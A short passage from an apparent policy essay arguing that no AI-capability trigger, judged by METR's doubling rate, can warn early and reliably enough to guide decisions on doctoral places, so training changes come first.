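A lower threshold would give more warning but also produce more false alarms. At METR's latest rate, a signal that gave six years' warning would have to come about 20 doublings early, when the kind of evidence available today could hardly show whether AI would become a researcher or remain a useful assistant. So no trigger based on AI's abilities is likely to be both early and reliable enough for decisions about doctoral places. A council has to make some changes to training before the signal arrives, and should choose ones that would still help students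 if it never comes.
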